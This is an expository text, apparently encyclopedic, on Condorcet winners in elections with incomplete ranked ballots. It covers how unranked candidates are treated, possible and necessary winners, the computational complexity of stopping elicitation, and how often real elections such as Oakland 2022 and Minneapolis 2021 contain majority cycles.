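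Voters may also leave out candidates for strategic reasons. In a variant of the 100-voter example, 25 voters list B then A, 30 list C then B, and the 45 who support A all prefer B to C. If A's supporters rank B second, B beats A 55–45 and C 70–30. If they list only A, then under the bottom reading C beats B 30–25, B still beats A, and A beats C 70–30. This creates a majority cycle, and A wins if the fallback is to elect the candidate with the most first choices. The listed-pairs reading would discourage this tactic, since a ballot listing only A would no longer help A against anyone. But it would also discard the ballots of voters who list one candidate because they have no further preferences to express.

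Any of these motives can produce the same ballot, so no single interpretation fits every voter. Doucette and Cohen note that the right interpretation of unranked candidates depends on the election. Their software places unranked candidates below ranked ones in every SOI dataset because, they say, many of the original elections effectively did the same.

### Filling the gaps

Many voting methods and statistical tests need complete rankings, so researchers sometimes fill in what voters left out. The simplest way is at random. In the original 100-voter example, that means tossing a coin for each of A's 45 supporters to decide whether B or C comes second. B needs at least 21 of the 45 to beat C and remain the Condorcet winner, which happens about 72% of the time. B and C tie 9% of the time, and C beats B 19% of the time, which creates a cycle.

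A single random completion can therefore change the result, so it is worth repeating. In *Conventional Machine Learning for Social Choice*, Doucette, Larson and Cohen randomly completed Irish and Debian ballots 100 times per dataset. Chance matters less in larger elections. If every group in the example were 1,000 times bigger, B would lead C by 5,000 votes before completion, and the coin tosses would typically move the margin by only about 200. Random completion then gives almost the same result as treating the unranked candidates as tied.

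The more serious objection is that real voters don't choose at random. Mattei and Walsh warn that randomly extending ballots and discarding incomplete ones both introduce many assumptions about the data. They also compared PrefLib's incomplete ballots with a model in which every possible ranking, truncated or not, is equally likely. As a benchmark, they used an artificial population in which half of all complete rankings never occur. With more than four or five candidates, the real ballots differed from the model more than this population did.

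Another approach is to fill in missing rankings in proportion to how other voters ranked the candidates. McCune and Wilson (2026) do this for real three-candidate elections in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, and also analyse the original ballots. They complete only ballots that list one candidate, since they treat a ballot that lists two as ranking the remaining candidate last.

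The result depends on which voters supply the proportions. If everyone who compared B with C supplies them, A's supporters are divided between B and C in the ratio 30 to 25, and B wins by about 54.5 to 45.5. Filling gaps this way never changes who wins a contest, because it preserves the ratio of votes. But in this example all the voters supplying the ratio put B or C first, so their preferences may be a poor guide to those of A's supporters.

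Using voters with the same first choice seems more sensible, but few of them may have listed a second choice. Suppose five of A's supporters had done so, one choosing B and four choosing C. On the stated preferences, B would beat C 31–29. Dividing A's other 40 supporters in the same proportions as these five gives 8 to B and 32 to C. C would then beat B 61–39, and there would be a cycle instead of a Condorcet winner.

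Doucette and Cohen use machine learning to predict missing preferences from the rankings that voters did give. To test this method, they take complete ballots, delete preferences in a pattern learned from the real incomplete ballots, fill the gaps, and compare the result with the one from the original ballots. Because the original ballots come from people who ranked everyone, the test can't show whether voters who stop early have different preferences.

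Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, delete voters and candidates until every remaining ballot is complete. This avoids guessing missing preferences, but the resulting election differs from the one that took place.

### How much the gaps matter

Ballots often leave many candidates unranked. When Mattei and Walsh introduced PrefLib, it had 220 sets of complete strict rankings and 118 sets of incomplete ones. They put the average level of incompleteness at 80% for the incomplete sets from real elections, where many voters named only a favourite.

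Whether truncation changes the winner depends heavily on how much voters agree. Ayadi and colleagues used the Mallows model to simulate elections with seven candidates and cut each ballot to its top one or two names. They checked how often the winner stayed the same under several methods, including Copeland's, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and therefore elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The results below are for 500 voters. Each swap away from the model's reference ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by the factor shown, so a lower factor means more agreement.

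| Factor per swap | Same Copeland winner, one name listed | Same Copeland winner, two names listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 84% |
| 1 (impartial culture) | 32% | 43% |

Tomlinson and colleagues took 168 real elections from PrefLib, shortened the ballots to various lengths, and counted them by ranked-choice voting, treating voters as indifferent among candidates they didn't list. The winner changed with ballot length in a quarter of the elections, though only one election had three different winners. An earlier study of five PrefLib elections found no changes. The one-in-four figure measures the effect of removing rankings, not of switching between the bottom and listed-pairs readings. It also doesn't carry over directly to Condorcet winners, because shorter ballots can change the ranked-choice winner by altering the order of elimination, even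 if every head-to-head result stays the same.

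## Winners that hold however the missing preferences are filled in

Random completion and prediction both replace missing preferences with guesses. A more cautious approach is to consider every possible completion and find the results that hold in all of them.

A completion extends each voter's ballot to a full ranking without changing any preference already on it. Konczak and Lang (2005), in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, call a candidate a possible Condorcet winner if they are the Condorcet winner in at least one completion, and a necessary Condorcet winner if they are in every completion. An election can have several possible Condorcet winners but at most one necessary one, and it may have none of either kind.

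These definitions suit voters who have a full ranking but have revealed only part of it, perhaps because they ran out of spaces on the ballot or haven't voted yet. They are less suitable for voters who are indifferent between two candidates or refuse to compare them.

*Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) gives an example with three voters and three candidates, A, B and C. Voter 1 says only that A is the best, voter 2 says only that B is better than A, and voter 3 ranks C > A > B. These ballots can be completed in six ways.

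| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | B > A > C | A |
| A > B > C | B > C > A | None |
| A > B > C | C > B > A | C |
| A > C > B | B > A > C | A |
| A > C > B | B > C > A | C |
| A > C > B | C > B > A | C |

A and C are possible Condorcet winners, but neither is a necessary one. If voter 2 adds that A is better than C, only the two completions with B > A > C remain. A is then the necessary Condorcet winner, even though voter 1 still hasn't compared B with C.

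### Testing a candidate

Listing every completion is practical only in tiny elections. A ballot that names one of ten candidates has 9! = 362,880 completions, and two such ballots can be completed in more than 130 billion combinations. Pairwise counts are enough to determine whether a candidate is the Condorcet winner in every completion.

As before, W voters prefer X to Y, L prefer Y to X, and U leave the pair open. In the worst case for X, all U of those voters prefer Y, so X is certain to beat Y only if it has an absolute majority, W > L + U. In the best case, all U prefer X, so X can beat Y only if W + U > L, which means that the L voters who prefer Y make up less than half of all voters.

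A voter's preference is certain if the ballot states it or if it follows by transitivity, so a voter who states A > B and B > C certainly prefers A to C. X is a necessary Condorcet winner if, for each rival, more than half of all voters certainly prefer X to that rival. X is a possible Condorcet winner if, for each rival, fewer than half of all voters certainly prefer that rival to X.

X is not a necessary winner if it fails to beat some rival in some completion, so the first test can treat each rival separately. The second test can too, even though a possible winner must beat all rivals in the same completion, because one completion gives X its best result against every rival. On each ballot, this completion ranks the candidates whom the voter certainly prefers to X at the top, X directly below them, and everyone else below X.

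This never contradicts a ballot. If a voter prefers Z to someone in the top group, then by transitivity they also prefer Z to X, so Z is in the top group too. X now ranks above every candidate the ballot allows it to, so it gets its best result against all rivals at once. *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes* (Lang, Pini and colleagues, 2011) proves this by showing that lifting X this way never creates a cycle within a ballot. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) uses the same step to help identify candidates who cannot win.

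Counting n voters' preferences among m candidates means checking m(m − 1)/2 pairs on each ballot, so the work grows roughly in proportion to nm². A million ballots with ten candidates require 45 million checks, which a computer can do quickly.

Anyone who has the pairwise counts and the total number of voters can run both tests without seeing the ballots. Lang and colleagues show that pairwise results are not enough for some voting rules, such as knockouts. Suppose the only voter ranks A above B and leaves C unplaced. If we consider each pair separately, the voter could also prefer B to C and C to A, and B could then win a knockout in which C first beats A and then loses to B. But no ranking contains all three preferences, so B cannot win.

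A candidate with only a relative majority against every rival may fail the first test but always passes the second, because L must be less than half of all voters if W is greater than L.

### The 100-voter example

In the 100-voter example, 45 voters list only A, 30 list B then A, and 25 list C then B. If voters prefer every listed candidate to every unlisted one, the certain preferences give the same counts as the bottom reading, and only the 45 A voters' ranking of B and C is unknown.

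A is not a possible Condorcet winner because 55 voters prefer B to A, and C is not one because 75 prefer A to C. B is a possible Condorcet winner because only 45 voters certainly prefer A to B and only 25 certainly prefer C to B. But B is not a necessary Condorcet winner, because only 30 voters certainly prefer B to C.

If k of A's supporters prefer B to C, B gets 30 + k votes against C's 70 − k. B is the Condorcet winner if k is at least 21. If k is 20, B and C tie 50–50 and there is no Condorcet winner. If k is 19 or less, C beats B, B beats A and A beats C, which is a majority cycle.

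The tests don't depend on how likely each completion is. B wins in about 72% of completions, the same figure as in the coin-toss calculation. If every group were 1,000 times larger, B would win in almost all completions but still wouldn't be a necessary winner. When too many candidates could still win, Lang suggests counting the completions in which each one does, though an exact count can be hard to compute.

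The results also depend on where unlisted candidates can appear in a voter's ranking. Suppose the candidates were films, and voters listed only those they had seen. An unlisted film could belong anywhere in a voter's ranking, so the 45 ballots for A would give no information about how those voters rank the three films. At most 30 voters would certainly prefer any given film to any other, so all three would be possible Condorcet winners. Lang notes that with such ballots, almost every candidate typically remains a possible winner.

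### Whether anyone is certain to win

The test for a necessary winner determines only whether a particular candidate is certain to win, not whether a Condorcet winner is certain to exist or can still exist. A Condorcet winner can still exist exactly when at least one candidate is a possible winner.

For example, suppose 25 of A's 45 supporters reveal that they rank C second. Fifty voters then certainly prefer C to B, so B can at best tie with C. A and C were already ruled out, so no Condorcet winner can exist, even though 20 ballots still don't compare B with C.

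If only one candidate is a possible winner, a Condorcet winner is certain to exist only if that candidate is a necessary winner. But when there are several possible winners, a Condorcet winner may be certain to exist even though none of them is a necessary winner. This happens in a five-voter version of an example from Konczak and Lang. Two voters put A first and D last but haven't ordered B and C. The other three rank C > B > A but haven't placed D.

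C is certain to beat A and B, because three of the five voters prefer C to both. The first two voters prefer C to D, so D can beat C only if the other three all put D above C. Those three would then be ranking D first, which would make D the Condorcet winner. This happens in 4 of the 256 completions, and C is the Condorcet winner in the other 252. If the second group had four voters instead of three, C and D could tie, and a Condorcet winner would no longer be certain.

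Knowing that preferences are single-peaked can also guarantee a winner. In *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, Walsh (2007) assumes that the candidates' left-to-right order is known and the number of voters is odd. For each voter, Walsh finds the leftmost and rightmost candidates who could be that voter's favourite. The possible Condorcet winners range from the median of the leftmost favourites to the median of the rightmost favourites. If both medians are the same candidate, that candidate is the necessary winner.

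Take candidates A, B, C and D, from left to right, and five voters.

| Voter | What the voter has said | Possible favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is best | A |
| 2 | B > C | A or B |
| 3 | B > A and C > D | B or C |
| 4 | C > B | C or D |
| 5 | D is best | D |

The leftmost favourites are A, A, B, C and D, with median B. The rightmost are A, B, C, D and D, with median C. The Condorcet winner is therefore either B or C, and one more answer, from voter 3, would show which.

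Assuming single-peaked preferences would also determine the winner in the 100-voter example. Voters who list B then A must rank C last, and those who list C then B must rank A last. The middle candidate on the line is never ranked last, so B must be in the middle. A's supporters must then rank B above C, so B beats C 75–25 and is the winner.

### When to stop asking voters

Collecting preferences takes time, so organisers may want to stop as soon as the result is settled. Walsh (2008), in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation*, distinguishes three cases: one candidate is certain to be the Condorcet winner, no candidate can be, or the answer is still open. A computer can identify the case in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. This holds even if some votes carry more weight than others, as at a shareholders' meeting.

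In the 100-voter example, an organiser could ask A's supporters one by one whether they prefer B or C. The organiser can stop once 21 have chosen B, which makes B the necessary winner, or once 25 have chosen C, which rules out a Condorcet winner. This takes at least 21 answers and could take all 45. Removing C from the list would make the questions unnecessary, since B is certain to beat A.

When the aim is to find a Condorcet winner, voters can't just forget about candidates who are not possible winners, although Konczak and Lang suggest that they could. In the example, C is not a possible winner, but the only useful question is whether A's supporters prefer B or C. It also isn't safe to stop when only one possible winner remains, although it would be under a rule that always elects exactly one candidate.

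In another method, which Lang attributes to Kalech and colleagues, all voters give their first choice, then their second, and so on until there is a necessary winner. Lang reports that in practice this greatly reduces how much voters have to reveal. Under any rule that meets the Condorcet criterion, the organiser can stop once there is a necessary Condorcet winner. But if no Condorcet winner can exist, the organiser may need more preferences to determine who wins under the rule.

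Whether the organiser collects whole ballots or individual comparisons does not affect how hard the stopping test is for a Condorcet winner. Walsh finds that it does matter for a knockout with weighted votes and at least four candidates. There, the test takes polynomial time if each voter has given either a full ranking or nothing, but is computationally hard if voters have answered separate questions about pairs.

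Walsh's proof uses a knockout in which A meets B, the winner meets C, and the winner of that contest meets D. Each unfinished ballot puts A above C. For C to win, B must beat A and then lose to C. The weights allow this only if at least half the unfinished weight puts B above A and at least half puts C above B. No ballot can do both, since that would put C above A. C can therefore win only if the unfinished ballots can be split into two groups of equal weight, and finding such a split is a well-known hard problem. A Condorcet winner has to win only its own contests, so ranking it as high as possible on every ballot is enough, and no such split is needed.

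The ease of the calculation also makes manipulation easier. A group of voters who know everyone else's ballots can make a candidate the Condorcet winner, if that is possible at all, by ranking that candidate first. Walsh therefore sees a tension between making it easy to decide when to stop and making an election hard to manipulate.

### Why other voting rules are harder

Konczak and Lang also claimed that possible winners are easy to find under all positional scoring rules, which give candidates points for their places on each ballot. Xia and Conitzer (2011), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, found a mistake in their proof, though it doesn't affect the tests for Condorcet winners. The table compares these tests with results for other rules when all votes have equal weight and the number of candidates is unlimited. "Easy" means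 a polynomial-time method exists. "Hard" means one exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Rule or requirement | Can a given candidate win? | Must a given candidate win? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Easy | Easy |
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Borda count | Hard | Easy |
| Maximin | Hard | Easy |
| Copeland | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked pairs | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked-choice voting | Hard | Hard |

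Maximin elects the candidate whose weakest head-to-head result is best. Ranked pairs builds a ranking from the pairwise results, starting with the largest majorities and skipping any result that contradicts those already included. Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs all elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Checking for a necessary or possible Condorcet winner is still easy under these rules. When no Condorcet winner exists, the winner can depend on contests among the other candidates.

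Under a scoring rule, placing a candidate as high as possible on an incomplete ballot can keep that candidate from winning. Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, gives an example in which first place earns three points, second and third earn one each, and last earns none. After four complete ballots, A and B have eight points each, and C has four. The fifth voter has said only that B is better than A. If A is placed as high as possible, the ballot starts with B and then A, and B wins by 11 points to 9. If the voter instead ranks C > B > A > D, A still earns one point but B earns one rather than three, so A and B tie for the win with nine points each.

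Kenig proves that placing a candidate as high as possible is safe if each ballot ranks groups of candidates and leaves only the order within groups open, as truncated ballots do. Finding possible winners is then easy for k-approval, which gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. It remains hard for the Borda count even with truncated ballots, as Chakraborty, Delemazure and colleagues (2021) note in *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners*. These are worst-case results, however. In experiments with real and synthetic data, Chakraborty and colleagues found that optimisation software could find possible winners in realistic elections when combined with shortcuts that often avoided the hardest calculations.

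### When only positions are known

Sometimes the data are totals rather than partial ballots. A position matrix records how many voters rank each candidate first, second, third and so on, but not which positions came from the same ballot. This is enough to calculate Borda scores, but usually not to identify a Condorcet winner.

In Saari's 81-voter example, either A or B can be the Condorcet winner given the same position matrix, which counts how many voters rank each candidate first, second and third. The example includes a cyclic block of ten voters with each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Replacing them with ten voters for each of A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C leaves the matrix unchanged. But A's 41–40 win over B becomes a 50–31 win for B, who also beats C 59–22.

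In *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined how often this happens. They generated 480 elections with eight candidates and 80 voters, using models that included impartial culture, the Mallows model and single-peaked preferences. For each position matrix, they calculated which candidates could be the Condorcet winner in some election with that matrix.

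Of the 480 elections, 94 had no Condorcet winner, but only two position matrices ruled one out. In the other 92 cases, different ballots with the same position totals would have produced a winner. On average, 2.6 candidates per matrix could have been the Condorcet winner, and 120 matrices allowed four or more. These figures come from a mixture of artificial elections, so they don't show how often position totals would be inconclusive in real ones.

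A position matrix can still rule out some candidates, because it determines each candidate's Borda score, which is the total number of votes they receive across all their head-to-head contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each contest, so their Borda score must be more than half the maximum. If every candidate appears equally often in every position, they all score exactly half the maximum, so there is no Condorcet winner.

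Boehmer and colleagues developed a more detailed polynomial-time test. It compares how often groups of rivals appear near the top of ballots with how often the candidate appears above them. A candidate can pass the test even if they couldn't be the Condorcet winner, but this happened for only six candidates, each in a different one of the 480 matrices. Boehmer and colleagues left open whether any polynomial-time test can always give the right answer.

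## How often real ranked ballots contain a Condorcet winner

Judging by voters' stated preferences, about 99% of public elections with ranked ballots have a Condorcet winner, far more than random rankings would produce. However, about a quarter of small online polls have none.

### Public elections

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, tested a new voting method on four large sets of ballots and counted the Condorcet winners in each.

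| Data | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Australian states and mayors | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 328 (100%) |
| CIVS online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 16,425 (73.6%) |

*Polls with a Condorcet winner only.

The Scottish data cover almost every council election in 2012, 2017 and 2022, plus some from Glasgow in 2007. Most wards elect three or four councillors by single transferable vote, a ranked-choice method for filling several seats. In these wards, a Condorcet winner is the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest for a single seat. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, describe the same elections, which had between 661 and 14,207 voters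 each. Only 13.2% of the ballots rank every candidate or all but one. According to *New fairness criteria for truncated ballots in multi-winner ranked-choice elections* (2024), 14% of Scottish ballots rank only one candidate.

Two of the 14 Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner may lack one because of a tie rather than a cycle. In both, the minimax method, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, ends in a tie. This happens when two otherwise unbeaten candidates draw with each other.

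The American set consists of 510 political elections from 2004 to 2024 and 28 elections for offices in the American Psychological Association. Other researchers have analyzed some of the same elections. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) covers 182 single-winner political elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. The races ranged from town councils to statewide offices and had up to 35 candidates. All but one had a Condorcet winner, although 72 of them did not let voters rank every candidate. In *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, Calia, Conigliari and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 452 single-seat political elections, most of them American.

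Of the 1,171 elections in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (Dickerson, Martin and McCune, 2023), 13 had no Condorcet winner. The dataset contains 1,066 Scottish elections, 82 American political elections and 23 from the American Psychological Association, with 3 to 14 candidates each. All these studies draw on overlapping archives, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

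For partial ballots, Graham-Squire and McCune use the bottom reading, which ties all unranked candidates for last place, and so do Dickerson and colleagues. Todd and Volić's margins for a Minneapolis election match that reading to within a few votes. A Condorcet winner in these figures therefore usually has a relative majority over each rival, but not necessarily an absolute one.

### Oakland's cycle

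One of the two American elections without a Condorcet winner was for a school board seat in Oakland, California, in November 2022. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) gives the ballots for the three official candidates, Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. The table below groups voters who ranked only two candidates with those who also ranked the third.

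| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| Hutchinson > Manigo > Resnick | 3,563 |
| Hutchinson > Resnick > Manigo | 2,337 |
| Hutchinson only | 2,327 |
| Manigo > Hutchinson > Resnick | 4,194 |
| Manigo > Resnick > Hutchinson | 2,150 |
| Manigo only | 1,846 |
| Resnick > Hutchinson > Manigo | 3,095 |
| Resnick > Manigo > Hutchinson | 3,180 |
| Resnick only | 3,740 |

To compare Manigo with Hutchinson, we add Manigo's 8,190 first choices to the 3,180 Resnick supporters who ranked Manigo second. This gives Manigo 11,370 votes to Hutchinson's 11,322. We calculate the other two contests the same way.

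| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370–11,322 | 48 |
| Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421–12,165 | 256 |
| Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352–11,753 | 599 |

Each candidate wins one head-to-head contest and loses one. Ranked-choice voting eliminated Manigo, who had 37 fewer first choices than Hutchinson, and Hutchinson then beat Resnick. Officials had first declared Resnick the winner because of a wrong setting in the counting software.

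The 48-vote margin is small compared with the number of incorrectly filled-in ballots. On 225 ballots the voter gave two candidates the same rank, and on 304 the voter skipped a rank and then ranked another candidate. Todd and Volić find the same cycle, with slightly different margins of 46, 299 and 557.

The other American case is a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with five candidates. Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, and McCune notes that the cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five.

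The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, is often mentioned with these two, but it had a Condorcet winner who lost. Andy Montroll beat Bob Kiss 4,067–3,477 and Kurt Wright 4,597–3,668 head to head. Montroll had the fewest first choices of the three, however, so ranked-choice voting eliminated him and elected Kiss.

### National surveys

Most national elections don't use ranked ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella reconstructed rankings from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which surveys voters after elections. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents, or about 1,700 per election.

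Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella counted a higher rating as a preference and equal ratings as indifference. They placed unrated parties below rated ones, then compared each pair, treating the country as a single district.

None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top, and only one presidential election did, in Peru in 2011. Weighting respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters removed that cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was then the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of resampled surveys.

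Each election's survey was resampled 10,000 times by drawing respondents at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no resample contained a cycle. The main exceptions were Peru's 2011 election, with cycles in 18% of resamples, and Iceland's 2003 election, with cycles in 11%. Weighting removed Peru's cycles here too.

Cycles are rare in the resamples even where the contests are close. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342–327, and the VVD beat GroenLinks, a green party, by 376–368. Reversing both results would create a cycle. But only respondents who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third count towards both reversals, and they were just 50 of the 938. Most people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD also prefer D66 to the VVD, so drawing more of them tends to increase D66's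 lead over the VVD.

Other studies partly disagree. Barbaro and Kurella cite earlier evidence of probable cycles in the 2016 American presidential election and the 1994 Danish election. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis's study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found that most had no party that strictly beat every other, though all had at least one unbeaten party.

Such a result can occur without cycles. If a win required an absolute majority, for example, none of the three Dutch parties would beat either of the others, since even 376 is well short of half of 938. All three would then be unbeaten, but none would be a Condorcet winner. Surveys with many indifferent respondents therefore provide better evidence that cycles are rare than that strict winners are common.

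### Small polls

In the CIVS data that Todd and Volić used, 5,884 of the 22,309 online polls, or 26.4%, have no Condorcet winner. Voters in these polls still seem to agree more than they would if they ranked candidates at random. Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely, a large election with eight to ten candidates has a Condorcet winner 51% to 59% of the time.

Some of the missing winners are probably due to ties. When 34 voters choose between two evenly matched options, the chance of a tie is about 14%. With 5,000 voters, it is about 1%. "No opinion" marks also reduce the number of voters who decide each contest.

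Boehmer and Schaar distinguished ties from cycles in a broad collection of data that includes sports results and city rankings. After reducing their data to complete rankings, they found a Condorcet winner in 86% of elections. In another 8%, some candidate was unbeaten but tied with at least one other, so ties explain more than half of the cases without a Condorcet winner. City rankings were the extreme case, with a Condorcet winner in only 37% and an unbeaten candidate in a further 28%.

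Condorcet winners can be common even in small electorates. Calia and colleagues found one in 75 of 77 sets of ballots for baseball awards, one of which had just 30 voters, and in 66 of 69 elections held by trade unions and similar organisations. Baseball writers judge players on the same season's results and publish their votes, which may make their rankings more similar.

### Why public elections do so well

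Part of the explanation may be that few candidates have a serious chance, which makes a cycle less likely. In Minneapolis, two of the five candidates lost to each of the other three by about 2,000 votes or more, so a cycle could involve only the leading three. But this can't account for most of the difference. If every public election in the first table had three serious candidates and voters ranked them at random, about 170 of the 1,936 elections (8.8%) would have no Condorcet winner, compared with the actual number of 16.

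Large electorates also make a Condorcet winner more likely, as long as opinion is not evenly balanced or cyclical. Consistent with this, 1.3% of the Scottish elections lack a Condorcet winner, compared with 0.2% of the American and Australian elections, which have much larger electorates. But the Scottish elections also have more candidates and usually fill several seats, so electorate size may not explain the difference.

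Cycles may be rare because voters share a political axis. Strictly single-peaked preferences would guarantee a Condorcet winner, but large electorates don't have them. In Oakland, for instance, thousands of voters chose each of the six possible rankings of three candidates. Barbaro and Kurella argue that a looser pattern is enough, in which voters rank the middle candidate last less often than either of the other two.

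Published ballots allow a simple check of this idea. The table below covers only voters who ranked at least two of the final three candidates, and shows how many put each candidate last. The figures for the first three elections come from the ballots in Graham-Squire and McCune, and those for Oakland from McCune.

| Election | Condorcet winner | Share of voters placing each candidate last |
|---|---|---|
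| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich | Begich 6%, Peltola 46%, Palin 48% |
| Burlington, 2009 | Montroll | Montroll 13%, Kiss 35%, Wright 52% |
| Minneapolis, 2021 | None | Worlobah 28%, Gordon 31%, Arab 41% |
| Oakland, 2022 | None | Hutchinson 29%, Manigo 29%, Resnick 42% |

Alaska and Burlington each had a clear middle candidate whom few voters put last, while Minneapolis and Oakland did not. This pattern fits the explanation, but four unusual elections can't establish a rule. In two other elections with a Condorcet winner, San Francisco in 2020 and Pierce County, Washington, in 2008, the share of these voters who put the least disliked candidate last fell in between, at 20% and 22%.

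Barbaro and Kurella tested the explanation on their surveys by comparing each respondent's ratings with the distance between the respondent and the party on a left–right scale. Respondents tended to give lower ratings to parties farther from them. The full model accounts for 83% of the variation in ratings, but that includes differences between individuals and between elections, and distance alone accounts for about 51%. In most elections they needed two or three underlying dimensions to describe the ratings, so a single left–right line is only part of the explanation. They conclude that preferences need to be similar enough to avoid a cycle but don't have to fit any one pattern exactly.

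### Whether short ballots hide cycles

Elections may also have Condorcet winners because voters leave many candidates unranked. Calia and colleagues found that 41.8% of voters in 430 single-seat elections ranked only one candidate, and suggest that this may help explain why different voting methods so often pick the same winner. If every ballot ranked only one candidate, the bottom reading could not produce a cycle.

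One way to test this is to drop the ballots that rank only one of the final three candidates. Another is to keep them and fill in the missing second choices in proportion to those of other voters with the same first choice.

| Election | Winner with all ballots | Without single-choice ballots | With second choices filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich | Begich | Begich |
| Burlington, 2009 | Montroll | Montroll | Montroll |
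| Minneapolis, 2021 | None | Worlobah | None |
| Oakland, 2022 | None | Manigo | None |

The cycles in Minneapolis and Oakland depend on short ballots, and short ballots did not hide a cycle in any of these elections. Among Oakland voters who ranked at least two candidates, Manigo beats Hutchinson 9,524–8,995 and Resnick 9,907–8,612. But another 3,740 voters ranked only Resnick, and 1,846 ranked only Manigo. With those ballots added, Resnick beats Manigo, which creates the cycle.

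Dropping the short ballots also drops the voters who cast them, so it can't show what would have happened if everyone had ranked all three candidates. Filling in the missing second choices is an attempt to estimate that, and it gives the following results in Oakland.

| Contest | Votes after filling in second choices |
|---|---|
| Manigo beats Hutchinson | 13,265–13,167 |
| Hutchinson beats Resnick | 13,641–12,791 |
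| Resnick beats Manigo | 13,274–13,158 |

The cycle narrowly survives. If 50 more Resnick-only voters had preferred Hutchinson to Manigo, Hutchinson would have been the Condorcet winner. If instead 59 more Hutchinson-only voters had preferred Manigo to Resnick, Manigo would have been the winner. All three candidates are possible Condorcet winners because none of the original totals reaches half of the 26,432 voters. Tossing a coin for each missing second choice would preserve the cycle about 78% of the time and make Hutchinson the winner about 21% of the time.

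The Minneapolis cycle is less sensitive to small changes in the votes. Filling in the second choices raises its smallest margin to 175 votes, from 15 or 19 depending on how the ballots are processed. But this estimate still relies on ballots that let voters rank only three candidates.

Montroll's status as Burlington's Condorcet winner is fairly secure, although not certain. He would have beaten Wright however voters completed their ballots. To be sure of beating Kiss, he needed the support of 350 of the 1,289 voters who ranked only Wright, or 27%. Among Wright's supporters who chose between Montroll and Kiss, 75% preferred Montroll.

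No comparable test for Condorcet winners is available across all the Scottish elections, but McCune and Naber tested how completing partial ballots affects who wins council seats. Adding the strongest losing candidate to every partial ballot that had omitted that candidate changed the set of winners in 745 of the 1,070 elections. Filling in ballots in proportion to other voters' rankings changed it in only 130. If Condorcet winners behave the same way, many of the 1,056 Condorcet winners may not be necessary winners, though most would probably still win under a realistic completion. McCune and Wilson, who also filled in ballots proportionally, report a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of their real three-candidate elections.

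### How far the figures can be trusted

None of these collections is a random sample of elections, and some of the selection lowers the share with a Condorcet winner. Graham-Squire and McCune left out elections in which a candidate had a majority of first choices, which automatically makes that candidate a Condorcet winner. They estimate that there were at least 100 such elections. Dickerson and colleagues left them out too, and point out that elections for several seats tend to look close when analysed as if they had only one seat.

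Other kinds of selection also raise the share. Parties and primaries often remove candidates before voters rank anyone, as in Alaska, where a primary leaves at most four. In *Condorcet's Paradox*, Gehrlein (2006) surveyed earlier studies and concluded that cycles were not widespread, but that most known cases had many candidates. The 99% figure is therefore a poor guide to choices from a long, unfiltered list.

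Surveys have a different weakness, because researchers must convert ratings into rankings. A respondent who gives two parties the same score may still prefer one of them. Barbaro and Kurella tested this by adding a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which breaks almost all ties but can also reverse preferences between parties with similar scores. Over 10,000 repetitions per election, only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the repetitions, and Iceland's share fell to 2%. They also cite a German study in which respondents gave both ratings and rankings, and the two agreed closely.

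Putting unrated parties last might favour well-known parties. When Barbaro and Kurella instead replaced each missing rating with the median score that other respondents gave the party, cycles remained just as rare. But the Condorcet winner could change, so in a close election the finding that a winner exists is more reliable than the finding of which party it is.

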